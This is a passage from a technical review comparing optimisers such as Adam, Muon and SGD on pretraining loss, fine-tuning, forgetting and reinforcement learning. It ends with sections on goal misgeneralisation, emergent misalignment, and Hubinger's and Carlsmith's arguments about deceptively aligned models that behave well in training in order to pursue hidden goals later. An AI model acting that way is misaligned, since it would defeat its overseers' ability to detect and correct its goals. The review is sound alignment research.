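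They also tested transfer, meaning how well a pretrained model adapts to new data. They fine-tuned every language model with Adam on three sets of instructions and answers. The models pretrained with Muon had lower perplexity on all three sets and at both model sizes. For image models, they froze the pretrained network and trained only a new linear classifier. Networks pretrained with Muon matched or beat those pretrained with Adam and SGD on all eight combinations of network and dataset.

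In the smaller language model, the effective rank of the hidden activity, averaged over layers, was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. In an image transformer, it was 6.9 with Muon and 1.9 with Adam. The image transformer's final-layer margin, the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD.

### How much a lower loss explains

The table shows that the loss gap between optimisers varies widely from study to study. All the figures are for validation loss, but the models were trained on different kinds and amounts of text. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) used Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with SOAP at four data budgets.

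| Study | Parameters | Optimisers | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (web text) | 160 million | Adam, Muon | 0.36 |
| Jha and Reagen | 160 million | AdamW, Muon | 0.21 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 124 million | Adam, Muon | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| *Muon Meets Mamba* | 130 million | AdamW, Muon | 0.017 |
| Wen and colleagues | 520 million | AdamW, SOAP | 0.001 to 0.031 |

A loss gap of 0.36 is very large. Adam's loss fell by that much between steps 2,000 and 10,000 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so comparing optimisers across such a gap is rather like comparing a finished model with one that stopped a fifth of the way through training. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone could double AdamW's speed, which suggests that poor tuning may account for part of the largest gaps. The biography experiment used different text, so its own loss gap could be smaller,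 but the two studies with the clearest differences in rare facts and representations also have the largest loss gaps on web text.

Where the gap is small, the advantage on tasks can disappear. *Muon Meets Mamba* tested its two models on seven standard tasks after 50 billion tokens. Muon scored higher on four tasks and AdamW on three, with mean accuracies of 41.7% and 42.0% respectively. Most of the differences were within the noise, and models this small do little better than chance on several of the tasks, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

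*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) also found that models pretrained with Muon did better on average after fine-tuning. It attributes this mainly to pretraining, because these models already had a lower validation loss than those pretrained with AdamW. A lower loss before fine-tuning is also the simplest explanation for Ruan and colleagues' transfer results, though their experiments do not test it.

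Muon's advantage is not universal either. In *OptiSelect* (2026), 124-million-parameter models trained with AdamW or its variant AdEMAMix had the lowest losses on downstream tasks, while those trained with a version of Muon had higher losses. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that the amount of pretraining data can change whether Muon or AdamW performs better in fine-tuning.

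### What an average over tokens hides

The constant gap and the results on rare facts can both be correct, because neither of Zhang and colleagues' tests is sensitive to rare facts. Suppose one token in each batch of 1,024 depends on a rare fact, and one model gives that token a probability of 50% while the other gives it 1%. The loss on that token differs by 3.9, but the batch average differs by 0.004, a small fraction of the reported gap between Muon and Adam.

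Testing single tokens does not solve this problem, because the score still measures the difference relative to the variation in loss across all tokens. If the two models' losses differ by 3.9 on one token in a thousand and match on the rest, and the token losses have a standard deviation of 3, the score is 0.999. A developer relying only on the score would conclude that the models were practically the same, although one had learned a class of facts that the other mostly had not.

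To find such differences, an experimenter has to choose the tokens in advance, for example by how often the fact appears in the training data. Grouping them by how common the token type is would be only a rough substitute, since a rare fact can have a common word as its answer. The models should also have the same overall loss, and the difference between optimisers should exceed the difference between two runs of the same optimiser. Neither the biography experiment nor the test of the constant gap meets all these conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, pairs of models with different starting weights also passed the 0.95 threshold, so passing it does not show whether the optimiser matters more than the seed.

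### What next-token loss can detect

Users cannot tell two language models apart if both assign the same probabilities to the next token in every possible context. Validation loss measures much less, because it uses only the probability of the token that actually came next in each context from the validation text.

Suppose two models both give the correct next word a probability of 60%, but one puts the remaining 40% on a synonym and the other puts it on a factual error. They have the same loss on that token, but when they generate text by sampling, the second model makes a factual error there 40% of the time. Across a large corpus, part of this difference would show up in the loss on similar contexts with other continuations, though a rare context may have no similar ones.

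Small differences between models also accumulate over long answers. If two models' probabilities differ enough that they choose different tokens at least 2% of the time, the chance that they write the same 200-token answer is at most about 2%. Here the 2% difference per token is what remains even when an experimenter makes the models' random choices match as often as possible. Most such differences would be harmless changes of wording, and researchers have to test the answers to find out which ones matter. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, recommends reporting task results alongside the loss, but warns that prompt formats and chance variation can also change those results.

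Before Muon existed, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* what a matched loss doesn't measure. They generated artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate and trained models to fill in missing words until the loss was close to its minimum. At that minimum, a model's predictions equal the true probabilities, so all models that reach it make the same predictions on this kind of text. The models can still differ in their hidden layers, and therefore in what they learn from further training.

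Three comparisons showed that models with matched pretraining loss can perform differently on new tasks after further training. A model's accuracy on new tasks continued to rise after its pretraining loss had stopped falling. Larger models did better on new tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Models trained normally also did better than models trained with an extra objective designed to make them less useful for new tasks without raising their loss. The researchers trained every transformer with AdamW, so they did not test optimiser geometry.

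*Nexus* (2026) comes closer to testing the update rule itself. The experiments used the same hyperparameters for Nexus and the existing optimiser it builds on. At sizes up to 3 billion parameters, models trained with Nexus reached nearly the same pretraining loss as those trained with the base optimiser, but did better on downstream tasks. Its developers designed it to have this effect, so the result shows that an update rule can change downstream performance at nearly equal loss, but it doesn't show that Adam and Muon differ in this way.

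In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), some models that differed only in their weight decay during pretraining had similar pretraining losses but different accuracy on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. In three of the five groups of models, some with a lower pretraining loss did worse on those tasks. A difference between Adam and Muon after fine-tuning could therefore come from differences in weight decay as well as geometry, even if their pretraining losses match.

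## Fine-tuning: what a second stage of training keeps and overwrites

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model, training it further on much less data, such as worked maths problems or examples of following instructions. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* fine-tuned models on 20 million tokens after pretraining them on up to 154 billion. The optimiser's geometry may matter more at this stage, because many small changes to the weights would fit so little new data, and the model already has many abilities it could lose. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

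### Many ways to fit one new example

Suppose a linear model fits its old data perfectly, and fine-tuning adds one example with input (1, 2) and a target 1 higher than the model's current prediction. Any weight change Δ with Δ₁ + 2Δ₂ = 1 fits this example. Gradient descent moves the weights by (0.2, 0.4) and sign descent by (⅓, ⅓), as in the earlier example with this input. The squared loss on the old data rises from zero to the average of (Δ·x)² over the old inputs x. If the old inputs were all (1, 0), the loss is 0.04 after gradient descent and 0.11 after sign descent. If they were all (0, 1), the losses are 0.16 and 0.11.

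Both rules learn the new example perfectly, and which one forgets less depends on the old data. Natural gradient forgets least if its Fisher matrix is computed on the old inputs, because it then measures a weight change by how much that change alters the network's outputs on those inputs.

SGD, Adam and Muon don't use the old data during fine-tuning. The network forgets little only if the optimiser's measure of distance happens to resemble one based on that data.

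### Digit tasks in sequence

Pascanu and colleagues expected Shampoo to forget less than SGD or Adam because its preconditioner accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. SGD and Adam update each weight as if the others stayed fixed, so when several weights could each correct an error, they all move, overshoot together, and have to move back later. Pascanu and colleagues argue that this wasted movement spreads a network's activity over more directions than the task needs, so later tasks interfere with it more.

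The researchers trained small networks on three versions of the handwritten-digit dataset in turn, each with its pixels rearranged differently. In each of ten runs, SGD, AdamW and Shampoo started from the same weights. They tuned each optimiser separately and used the test error to decide when to stop training on each version. After the third version, Shampoo's networks had the highest average accuracy across all three, and their hidden activity had a lower effective rank.

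In a second experiment, a network learned the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it kept some of its accuracy on the earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not close the gap.

Each network used one optimiser throughout, so Shampoo may have found solutions that later training disturbs less, or its later steps may have been less disruptive. The role of low rank is also uncertain, because Muon, which is Shampoo without the averaging, tends to produce higher-rank activity than Adam in language models.

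Pascanu and colleagues use these experiments to illustrate their wider view that researchers should choose and design optimisers for the kinds of solution these tend to find, as well as for speed. The architecture determines which functions a network can represent, but training may be unable to reach some of them. For instance, recurrent networks can in principle perform any computation, but gradient descent may never find the weights for some computations because the gradient vanishes.

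They also answer a second objection, besides the one that a change of architecture could produce the same biases: that nobody should build in biases by hand when a model could learn everything from data. They reply that every training method already has biases, so researchers might as well understand and use them. This is a good reason to study optimisers' biases, but a developer using them to choose an optimiser for fine-tuning would also need to know which abilities it preserves.

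### Using the same optimiser twice

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, separated the effects of the two stages. They pretrained two 123-million-parameter models on 8 billion tokens of web text, one with AdamW and one with Muon. They then fine-tuned copies of each model on maths problems, instructions or code, some with AdamW and some with Muon. They measured learning by validation loss on the new task and forgetting by validation loss on web text. Because higher learning rates tend to increase both, they tried several rates, tested checkpoints during fine-tuning and compared the best trade-offs each optimiser reached.

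For both pretrained models and all three tasks, the optimiser used in pretraining gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more for the same amount of learning. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a public 7-billion-parameter model pretrained with AdamW, on maths problems. AdamW again gave the best trade-off, but they had no Muon-pretrained model of suitable size to test the reverse case.

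Their explanation starts from the inputs to each layer, which were sparser in the AdamW model, meaning that a few entries held more of the activity. Suppose a layer's input has 100 entries and a Euclidean length of 1. The absolute values add up to 1 if one entry holds all the activity, and to 10 if the activity is spread evenly. A sign-descent step changes every weight by η, so it can change each output by at most η in the first case and 10η in the second. The most a Muon step can change the output depends only on the input's Euclidean length, which is the same in both cases. Adam-like steps therefore disturb a model relatively little if its activity is sparse, as it tends to be after pretraining with Adam.

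Liu and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, fine-tuning with the same kind of optimiser as in pretraining limits forgetting to within a constant factor of the minimum possible for a given amount of learning. One assumption is that pretraining has shaped the network's activity to suit the optimiser's norm. The theorem explains how this shaping would reduce forgetting, but the evidence that the shaping occurs comes from the measurements of sparsity.

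Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found the same pattern in models with 561 million parameters. They pretrained one with Muon and one with Adam on about 11 billion tokens, adjusting the training so that both reached similar benchmark scores, and then fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text. They also tried LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and adds a low-rank change to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two small trainable matrices. The table gives the perplexity after fine-tuning as a fraction of its value before, averaged over three seeds.

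| Fine-tuning method | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When all the weights could change, switching optimisers for fine-tuning raised the final perplexity by about 3% for the Muon-pretrained model and 1% for the other. These differences are small, but each model did better with the optimiser used to pretrain it, so neither optimiser is simply better at fine-tuning.

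Qu and colleagues found a larger gap when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on maths. The model scored 61.7% on a maths test after fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. Its average score on five commonsense tests fell from 63.5% before fine-tuning to 56.8% with Adam and 55.4% with Muon, so the model trained with Muon learned less maths and also forgot more. After fine-tuning on code, the gap between the optimisers was no larger than the variation between seeds, and after fine-tuning on general instructions there was almost no gap.

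On maths and code, Muon also changed the direction of the weights 5.6 to 7.4 times as much as Adam did, by the paper's measure. On the general instructions, where the two optimisers did equally well, Muon changed it less than Adam did. Some of the performance lost by switching optimisers may therefore come from how far an optimiser moves the weights, as well as which way it moves them.

The two papers agree that switching optimisers makes full fine-tuning worse, whether the model was pretrained with Adam or Muon, and that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B with Muon causes more forgetting than with Adam. Qu and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the drop in performance from switching by 78% for the Adam-pretrained model and 39% for the Muon-pretrained one, and that it slightly reduced forgetting. Liu and colleagues found that for every LoRA checkpoint, some checkpoint from full fine-tuning with the original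 optimiser did better on both learning and forgetting. The results on forgetting are compatible because Qu and colleagues compared the methods at the learning rates that were best for the new task, and lowering the rate can also reduce forgetting in full fine-tuning.

### Memorising shuffled text

Liu and colleagues also compared models that used one optimiser for both stages. Before fine-tuning, the Muon model had a much lower loss than the AdamW model on the maths problems (3.20 against 3.51) and on the other two tasks. After fine-tuning, the Muon model still had a clearly better trade-off on instructions, but it was only slightly ahead on code and slightly behind on maths.

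They suspected that models trained with Muon memorise individual examples before learning the patterns those examples share. To test this, they trained new models on 40 million tokens of web text, divided into blocks of 1,024, and shuffled the tokens in about half the blocks. A model can learn the order of shuffled tokens only by memorising it. They then gave each model 128 tokens from its training text and checked whether it reproduced the next eight exactly.

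| Optimiser | Normal text | Shuffled text | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 44.8% | 12.2% | 1.14 |
| AdamW | 49.8% | 7.0% | 1.44 |
| SGD | 60.3% | 1.3% | 2.31 |

Muon reproduced more of the shuffled text and less of the normal text than any other optimiser. It also had the lowest training loss, so faster progress can't explain why it reproduced less normal text. The result resembles the earlier calculation with common and rare facts, in which gradient descent favours what many examples share and Muon gives more weight to what only a few contain.

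However, both scores measure recall of training text, and a model can memorise normal text too. The experiment does not test whether the SGD model would predict new text better, and its models were trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned, so it supports the explanation for the maths result only indirectly. The fine-tuning comparisons also do not test for wider changes in behaviour, such as the misalignment that sometimes follows narrow fine-tuning.

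### Does less forgetting make a better model?

*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* tested whether the advantage of matching the optimiser across stages extends to benchmark scores. The researchers pretrained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 24 billion tokens with seven mixtures of AdamW and Muon, choosing between the two at random for each step. They then fine-tuned each model three times with each of the same seven mixtures on a broad set of instructions, and averaged the scores on six benchmarks.

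A good score can come from a good pretrained model or a good fine-tuning optimiser, without any benefit from matching the two. To separate these effects, the study splits each score X into

X = μ + α + β + γ

Here μ is the overall mean, α is the average effect of the pretraining mixture, β is the average effect of the fine-tuning mixture, and γ is what remains. If matching helps, γ should be positive when the two mixtures are the same. γ was −0.2 points for AdamW followed by AdamW and +0.2 for Muon followed by Muon, both about the size of the variation between seeds. The fine-tuning mixture had a larger effect, from −0.9 points for pure AdamW to +0.7 for pure Muon.

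Matching reduced forgetting of the pretraining text but didn't raise benchmark scores. When training continued on the original kind of text instead, matching seemed to help if every combination used the same learning rate, but the advantage disappeared once the rate was tuned for each combination.

The study also pretrained models on 193 billion tokens, but only with pure AdamW or pure Muon. The table gives the average benchmark scores after fine-tuning.

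| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 24 billion tokens | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Muon, 24 billion tokens | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| AdamW, 193 billion tokens | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Muon, 193 billion tokens | 24.7 | 27.6 |

With the smaller budget, fine-tuning with Muon instead of AdamW gained 1.4 points for one model and 1.8 for the other. With the larger budget, it gained 2.9 points for the Muon-pretrained model and nothing for the AdamW-pretrained one. This looks like a benefit from using the same optimiser for pretraining and fine-tuning, and the 3-point difference between the models' gains is much larger than the variation between fine-tuning seeds. The paper's conclusion that switching optimisers does little harm is therefore supported mainly by the smaller-budget results.

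The same study compared the optimisers on public models pretrained with AdamW. Muon had the higher average score in five of six cases, although most differences were small. On Llama-2-7B, Muon scored 52.3% on the maths test and AdamW scored 50.4%, whereas Qu and colleagues found that AdamW scored higher with the same model and test. One study fine-tuned on a broad mixture of tasks and the other only on maths problems. Earlier evidence on public models was also inconclusive. *MuonAll* (2025) cites a study in which Muon and AdamW performed equally well in supervised fine-tuning.

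### More pretraining can reverse the ranking

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* is the largest of these comparisons, with nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models of 30 to 600 million parameters. It measured learning and forgetting much as Liu and colleagues did. Muon reached a lower pretraining loss at every model size and data budget. With little pretraining data, the Muon models also had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting after fine-tuning, but with enough data the AdamW models overtook them. On one maths dataset, the AdamW models moved ahead at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at 10 for the largest.

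The AdamW models did better after fine-tuning even though they started from a higher loss, so a lower pretraining loss does not guarantee a better starting point. Random noise was also added to the pretrained weights. In all 36 combinations of model size and data budget, it took more noise to raise the AdamW model's loss by a given amount, typically about 1.4 times as much as for the Muon model. With small budgets, Muon's lower starting loss could outweigh its greater sensitivity to noise.

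They offer a theoretical explanation based on how far the right answer's score exceeds the wrong answers' scores, relative to the spread of the wrong answers' scores. They prove that, in a one-matrix model that stores enough facts, this ratio is higher after one step of gradient descent than after one step of Muon. But when they replaced gradient descent with sign descent, which is closer to AdamW, the ratio stayed below Muon's even at the largest budget. The proof therefore does not directly explain the results for AdamW.

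The study's results also only partly support keeping the same optimiser for fine-tuning. For 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on maths, AdamW was always the better choice after pretraining with AdamW, but neither optimiser was consistently better after pretraining with Muon. Mixing in some pretraining text and penalising changes to weights that mattered for it, both standard remedies, reduced forgetting. AdamW models still had the advantage at large budgets, with one exception.

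These results are hard to reconcile with the scores of the 1.2-billion-parameter models. The model pretrained with Muon on 193 billion tokens (about 160 per parameter) still had higher benchmark scores after fine-tuning. One study measured loss after a short run on a single task, and the other accuracy after a longer run on many tasks. Nobody has yet applied both tests to the same models.

### Reinforcement learning of language models

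In reinforcement learning, developers often have a program check a language model's answers and reward the correct ones. Many different answers can earn the full reward, so the theorems about natural policy gradient are a reason to look for differences between models that earn equal rewards. Most comparisons of optimisers in this setting mainly measure how much reward the model earns and how quickly.

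*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared SGD with AdamW on three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After training on maths, SGD's average score over six tests ranged from 1.4 points below AdamW's to 2.6 points above it, depending on the model and the permitted answer length. These differences are small, since one question is worth 3.3 points on two of the tests. On code, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved about 8 percentage points more problems at the first attempt with SGD. SGD's performance is surprising because it usually works badly for pretraining transformers.

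Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that Adam's rescaling matters less here, because the typical gradient size varied 22 times less between weights than in supervised fine-tuning. But the effect of rescaling depends on relative differences, and the gradients were also smaller overall. In the 8-billion-parameter model, AdamW still changed about 9% of the weights by more than 0.00001, while SGD changed about 0.01%. Adam enlarges small updates that would otherwise disappear when the computer rounds the weights.

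These models scored similarly even though their weights had changed in very different ways. The study reports rewards, test accuracy and weight changes, so it does not establish whether the models also differed in how they solved problems or in what they forgot.

*When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on agents that do household tasks in a text-based simulation. In models of 500 million parameters, Muon at a high learning rate raised the success rate late in training by 11 to 24 percentage points, depending on the training objective. But its updates to the main weight matrices were 3.5 times as large as AdamW's, and the gain in final success disappeared when the researchers matched the update sizes. In one comparison at 3 billion parameters, tuning AdamW's learning rate also removed nearly all of Muon's advantage.

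Ruan and colleagues measured success and speed of learning, and recorded the randomness of the agents' choices only as a diagnostic.

Developers' experience is mixed. According to Ruan and colleagues, NVIDIA reported minor gains from introducing Muon after pretraining, while some engineering reports describe unstable training. Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning on Kimi K2 after pretraining it with a version of Muon, which shows that the combination can work at a very large scale. But without an otherwise identical model trained with AdamW, we can't tell how the optimiser affected the result.

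*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers* comes closest to measuring changes in behaviour. It used reinforcement learning to improve four models at maths, with three seeds per optimiser. Two were public Qwen3 models, and the others were the paper's two 1.2-billion-parameter models with the larger data budget. AdamW and Muon reached similar scores at their best learning rates. On a test of 500 problems, for example, the smaller Qwen3 model improved from 51.2% to 77.8% with AdamW and 78.2% with Muon.

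Tests on six benchmarks outside maths showed no clear difference in forgetting between the optimisers. At the same learning rate, AdamW generally moved the model's output distribution further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Forgetting was more closely related to this distance than to the learning rate or the total movement of the weights.

The optimiser used in pretraining made a larger difference than the one used in reinforcement learning. With either optimiser, reinforcement learning raised the loss on pretraining text by about 0.01 in the AdamW-pretrained model and 0.04 in the Muon-pretrained one. The researchers had only one pretrained model of each kind, so they cannot rule out that chance differences between the two pretraining runs caused the gap.

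## Whether the difference reaches goals

Loss, reward and benchmark scores do not show which goal a model would pursue when two goals call for different actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a situation from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

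This is goal misgeneralisation rather than a loss of competence, in which the agent would have died or got stuck. Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise by comparing how likely the agent's path through the level is under two explanations. The first is that the agent was pursuing some reward function, with the likelihood averaged over many possible reward functions. The second is that it was following a policy not optimised for anything. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and its path is more likely under the first explanation.

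### Four premises

An argument that optimiser geometry can change an agent's goal needs four premises:

1. Training leaves more than one goal consistent with the reward.
2. The optimiser helps to determine which of the consistent solutions the agent reaches.
3. Some of these solutions differ in goal, and not only in detail.
4. The difference survives training on large and varied data.

Each of the four premises has some support, but from different experiments, so there may be no single agent for which all four are true.

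### More than one goal can fit the reward

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of the first premise. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some new situation every policy that is optimal for one is very bad for the other. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal everywhere will then be optimal throughout training and fail in the new situation. The proof assumes that training may produce any capable agent that is optimal in the training situations, so it shows that a misgeneralising agent is among the possible results, but not that SGD or Adam would find it.

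Perfect ties between goals may be rare in practice, and a little data can break them. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour on the test levels. But an agent can learn the wrong goal even without a perfect tie. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, first always in the top right corner and then anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there.

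### How much the optimiser selects

Langosco and colleagues expect goal misgeneralisation to depend mostly on the biases of the model and the training algorithm. They trained all their video-game agents with PPO, so their results do not show how much the optimiser contributes. The support for the second premise comes from simpler settings, such as Gao and Jiang's photographs, where changing only the preconditioner changed the hidden labels, and from the theorems about tied policies.

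Some evidence from language models suggests that the difference does not reach goals. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to learn the narrow task without this side effect. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest such advantage shrank as they collected more answers, as would be expected if it came from sampling noise.

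So these schedules did not lead to a clearly better solution at the same loss. The experiment did not vary the update rule, and changing the optimiser could have an effect that changing the schedule does not. But it shows that training can be hard to steer from one solution to another even when many exist.

### A different goal or a different detail

Two agents can behave differently in new situations without either having anything as coherent as a goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested for coherence. They trained 108 agents in mazes that contained one object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and trained some of them further with a different object. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects.

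They used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, then used the scores to predict the agent's choices in the remaining pairs. In 90% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Each agent therefore had a roughly consistent ranking of the objects, although nothing in its training had required one.

Brown and Young also model how this ranking develops, and the model suggests where an optimiser could have an effect. They describe an object by a list φ of its features and give it the value φ·Sw. Here w is a short list of adjustable numbers, and S is a fixed matrix that determines how readily the agent comes to value each feature. In the model, training on a goal object changes w by gradient ascent until the object's value reaches a fixed level V. If w starts at zero, another object φ′ ends up with the value

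V · (φ′·Pφ)/(φ·Pφ), where P = SSᵀ

This is the same formula as for the solution that a preconditioner P selects in linear regression with one training example.

Suppose the goal is a red cross and V is 5. If P is the identity, the agent values the colour and the shape at 2.5 each, so it chooses a black cross and a red ring equally often. If P is diag(4, 1), with shape first, the agent values the shape at 4 and the colour at 1, and it chooses the black cross about 20 times as often as the red ring. The red cross has a value of 5 in both cases, so the two agents behave identically in training. In the second case, sign ascent instead of gradient ascent would give values of 3.3 for the shape and 1.7 for the colour, and odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of the black cross.

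The numbers in w summarise behaviour and are not the network's weights, so this calculation only illustrates what an optimiser effect could look like. Brown and Young interpret P as a measure of which objects the network's architecture treats as similar. They used one architecture and one training algorithm, PPO, with one random seed per agent, so their data cannot establish whether P also depends on the optimiser.

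Agents can also appear to have different goals because they recognise objects differently. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the random seed. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others the gem. The agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel went to the green line, while those that had used the red channel went to the gem.

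In a related test on plain backgrounds, the agents' preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference between a yellow gem and a red line. Much of the difference between agents in the gem test was therefore an arbitrary preference for one colour channel over another, although an observer who saw only that test might conclude that some agents cared about colour and others about shape. This preference could still send a capable agent to the wrong object, but it would not predict the agent's choices between objects that look alike in those channels.

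These experiments also show how much results can vary with the seed alone. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, only one remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. If 60% of agents trained with Adam and 40% of those trained with Muon preferred the line, the gap would be almost three times its standard error with 100 agents per optimiser, but smaller than its standard error with ten. An experiment with a few runs of each optimiser could easily miss an effect of this size, or appear to show one that doesn't exist.

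### Whether varied data removes the difference

The CoinRun result with 2% random coins is a reason to doubt the fourth premise, since varied data can remove the ambiguity that an optimiser would otherwise resolve. Developers can also choose training situations that expose a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares maximising average reward with minimising the largest regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible reward. Maximising average reward can leave a wrong goal in place if its failures are rare, while minimising the largest regret gives those failures more weight. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible under approximate maximisation of average reward but not under the regret objective. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policy the theorem describes.

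In Brown and Young's two-stage experiments, agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the feature that was new in the second goal. But the model predicted agents' preferences nearly as well when it ignored the order of the stages, so order explained only a small part of the variation.

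More data also can't distinguish between goals that lead to different actions only in situations absent from training. A developer can move a coin, but it is much harder to give a model a realistic opportunity to escape human control and then correct it for trying to escape. Arguments about deception concern goals that differ only in situations like this.

### What alignment writers expect gradient descent to favour

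Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea of deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). A deceptively aligned model has some other goal, and it behaves well in training because it expects this to protect its chance of pursuing that goal later. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that training is likely to produce such models by default.

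In the talk, Hubinger compares three kinds of model that all perform perfectly in training. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what its developers want and doing it. A deceptively aligned model has an unrelated long-term goal. Because all three behave the same in training, which one a developer gets depends on the biases of training. Hubinger makes one argument assuming that the path of training matters and another assuming that it does not.

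If the path matters, a model first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as moving right instead of collecting coins. Correcting a substitute brings diminishing returns, because once it agrees with the intended goal on 99% of the training examples, only the remaining 1% provide any training signal to correct it. Meanwhile, the model learns more about the world, eventually including how its own training works. Hubinger argues that a small change that extends the model's existing goal from the current task to the long term can then bring a large gain.

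With that change, a model that understands its training has a reason to do, for now, exactly what its developers want. Its performance improves at once, so gradient descent, which follows the steepest path, would make the change. After that, the content of the model's goal no longer affects its performance, so training no longer corrects the goal.

Hubinger assumes that if the training path does not matter, training finds roughly the simplest model that fits the data. Describing a complicated intended goal takes a lot of information, whereas a deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal and work out the rest as it runs. This extra reasoning makes the deceptive model slower, which counts against it. But Hubinger doubts that a preference for speed would be enough, because networks with only just enough capacity to fit their data tend to generalise badly. Hubinger acknowledges that the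 talk's clean division of models into three kinds is almost certainly false.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, takes the concern seriously but disputes several steps. One objection is that Hubinger's comparison leaves out a model that seeks only reward in the current episode. Such a model would improve as much in training as a deceptive one, so a large performance gain does not favour long-term goals over this alternative. Carlsmith also finds the argument from diminishing returns unclear. Developers could try to correct bad goals before a model understands its training, although their training examples might not cover every possible goal.

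Carlsmith's best guess is that honest models would win if finished models were compared directly, because deception requires extra reasoning. He therefore thinks deception would most likely arise if training happened to produce a suitable long-term goal early and the model locked it in. So Carlsmith thinks deception is more likely if the path of training matters, while Hubinger expects it either way. Both reason mainly from general evidence about how networks learn.

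Carlsmith also separates three questions that are conflated under the term "path dependence": whether different initial weights lead to different results, whether different training settings do, and whether it matters that training builds a model step by step. Much of Hubinger's evidence comes from repeated runs with different seeds, such as copies of the language model BERT that generalised differently after the same fine-tuning. These runs show that chance matters, but changing the optimiser changes the training settings, and that effect has to be tested separately.

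### Which steps might change under Adam or Muon

Both writers use gradient descent or SGD as a general name for training, but parts of their arguments depend on the update rule. Carlsmith discusses which high-reward goal is "nearest" to a model's current one, and defines nearness roughly by the direction in which reward rises most steeply. That direction depends on the distance measure the optimiser uses.

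If two changes to a network's goal are equally far away by SGD's Euclidean measure, one spread over many weights is much closer by sign descent's measure than one concentrated in a single weight. The nearest goal under SGD may therefore not be the nearest under Adam. Nobody knows how many weights would have to change to turn a short-term goal into a long-term one, so this doesn't show which optimiser would make deception more likely.

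The argument from diminishing returns also depends on the optimiser. Suppose one weight could correct the model's substitute goal, and its gradient is 1 on examples where the substitute fails and 0 on the others. SGD's average step shrinks to a hundredth of its original size as failures fall from 100% of examples to 1%. Adam divides the average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so with batches of 100 examples its average step falls by only about 30%. If every example also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, Adam's average step falls to about a tenth of its original size, still a much smaller reduction than SGD's.

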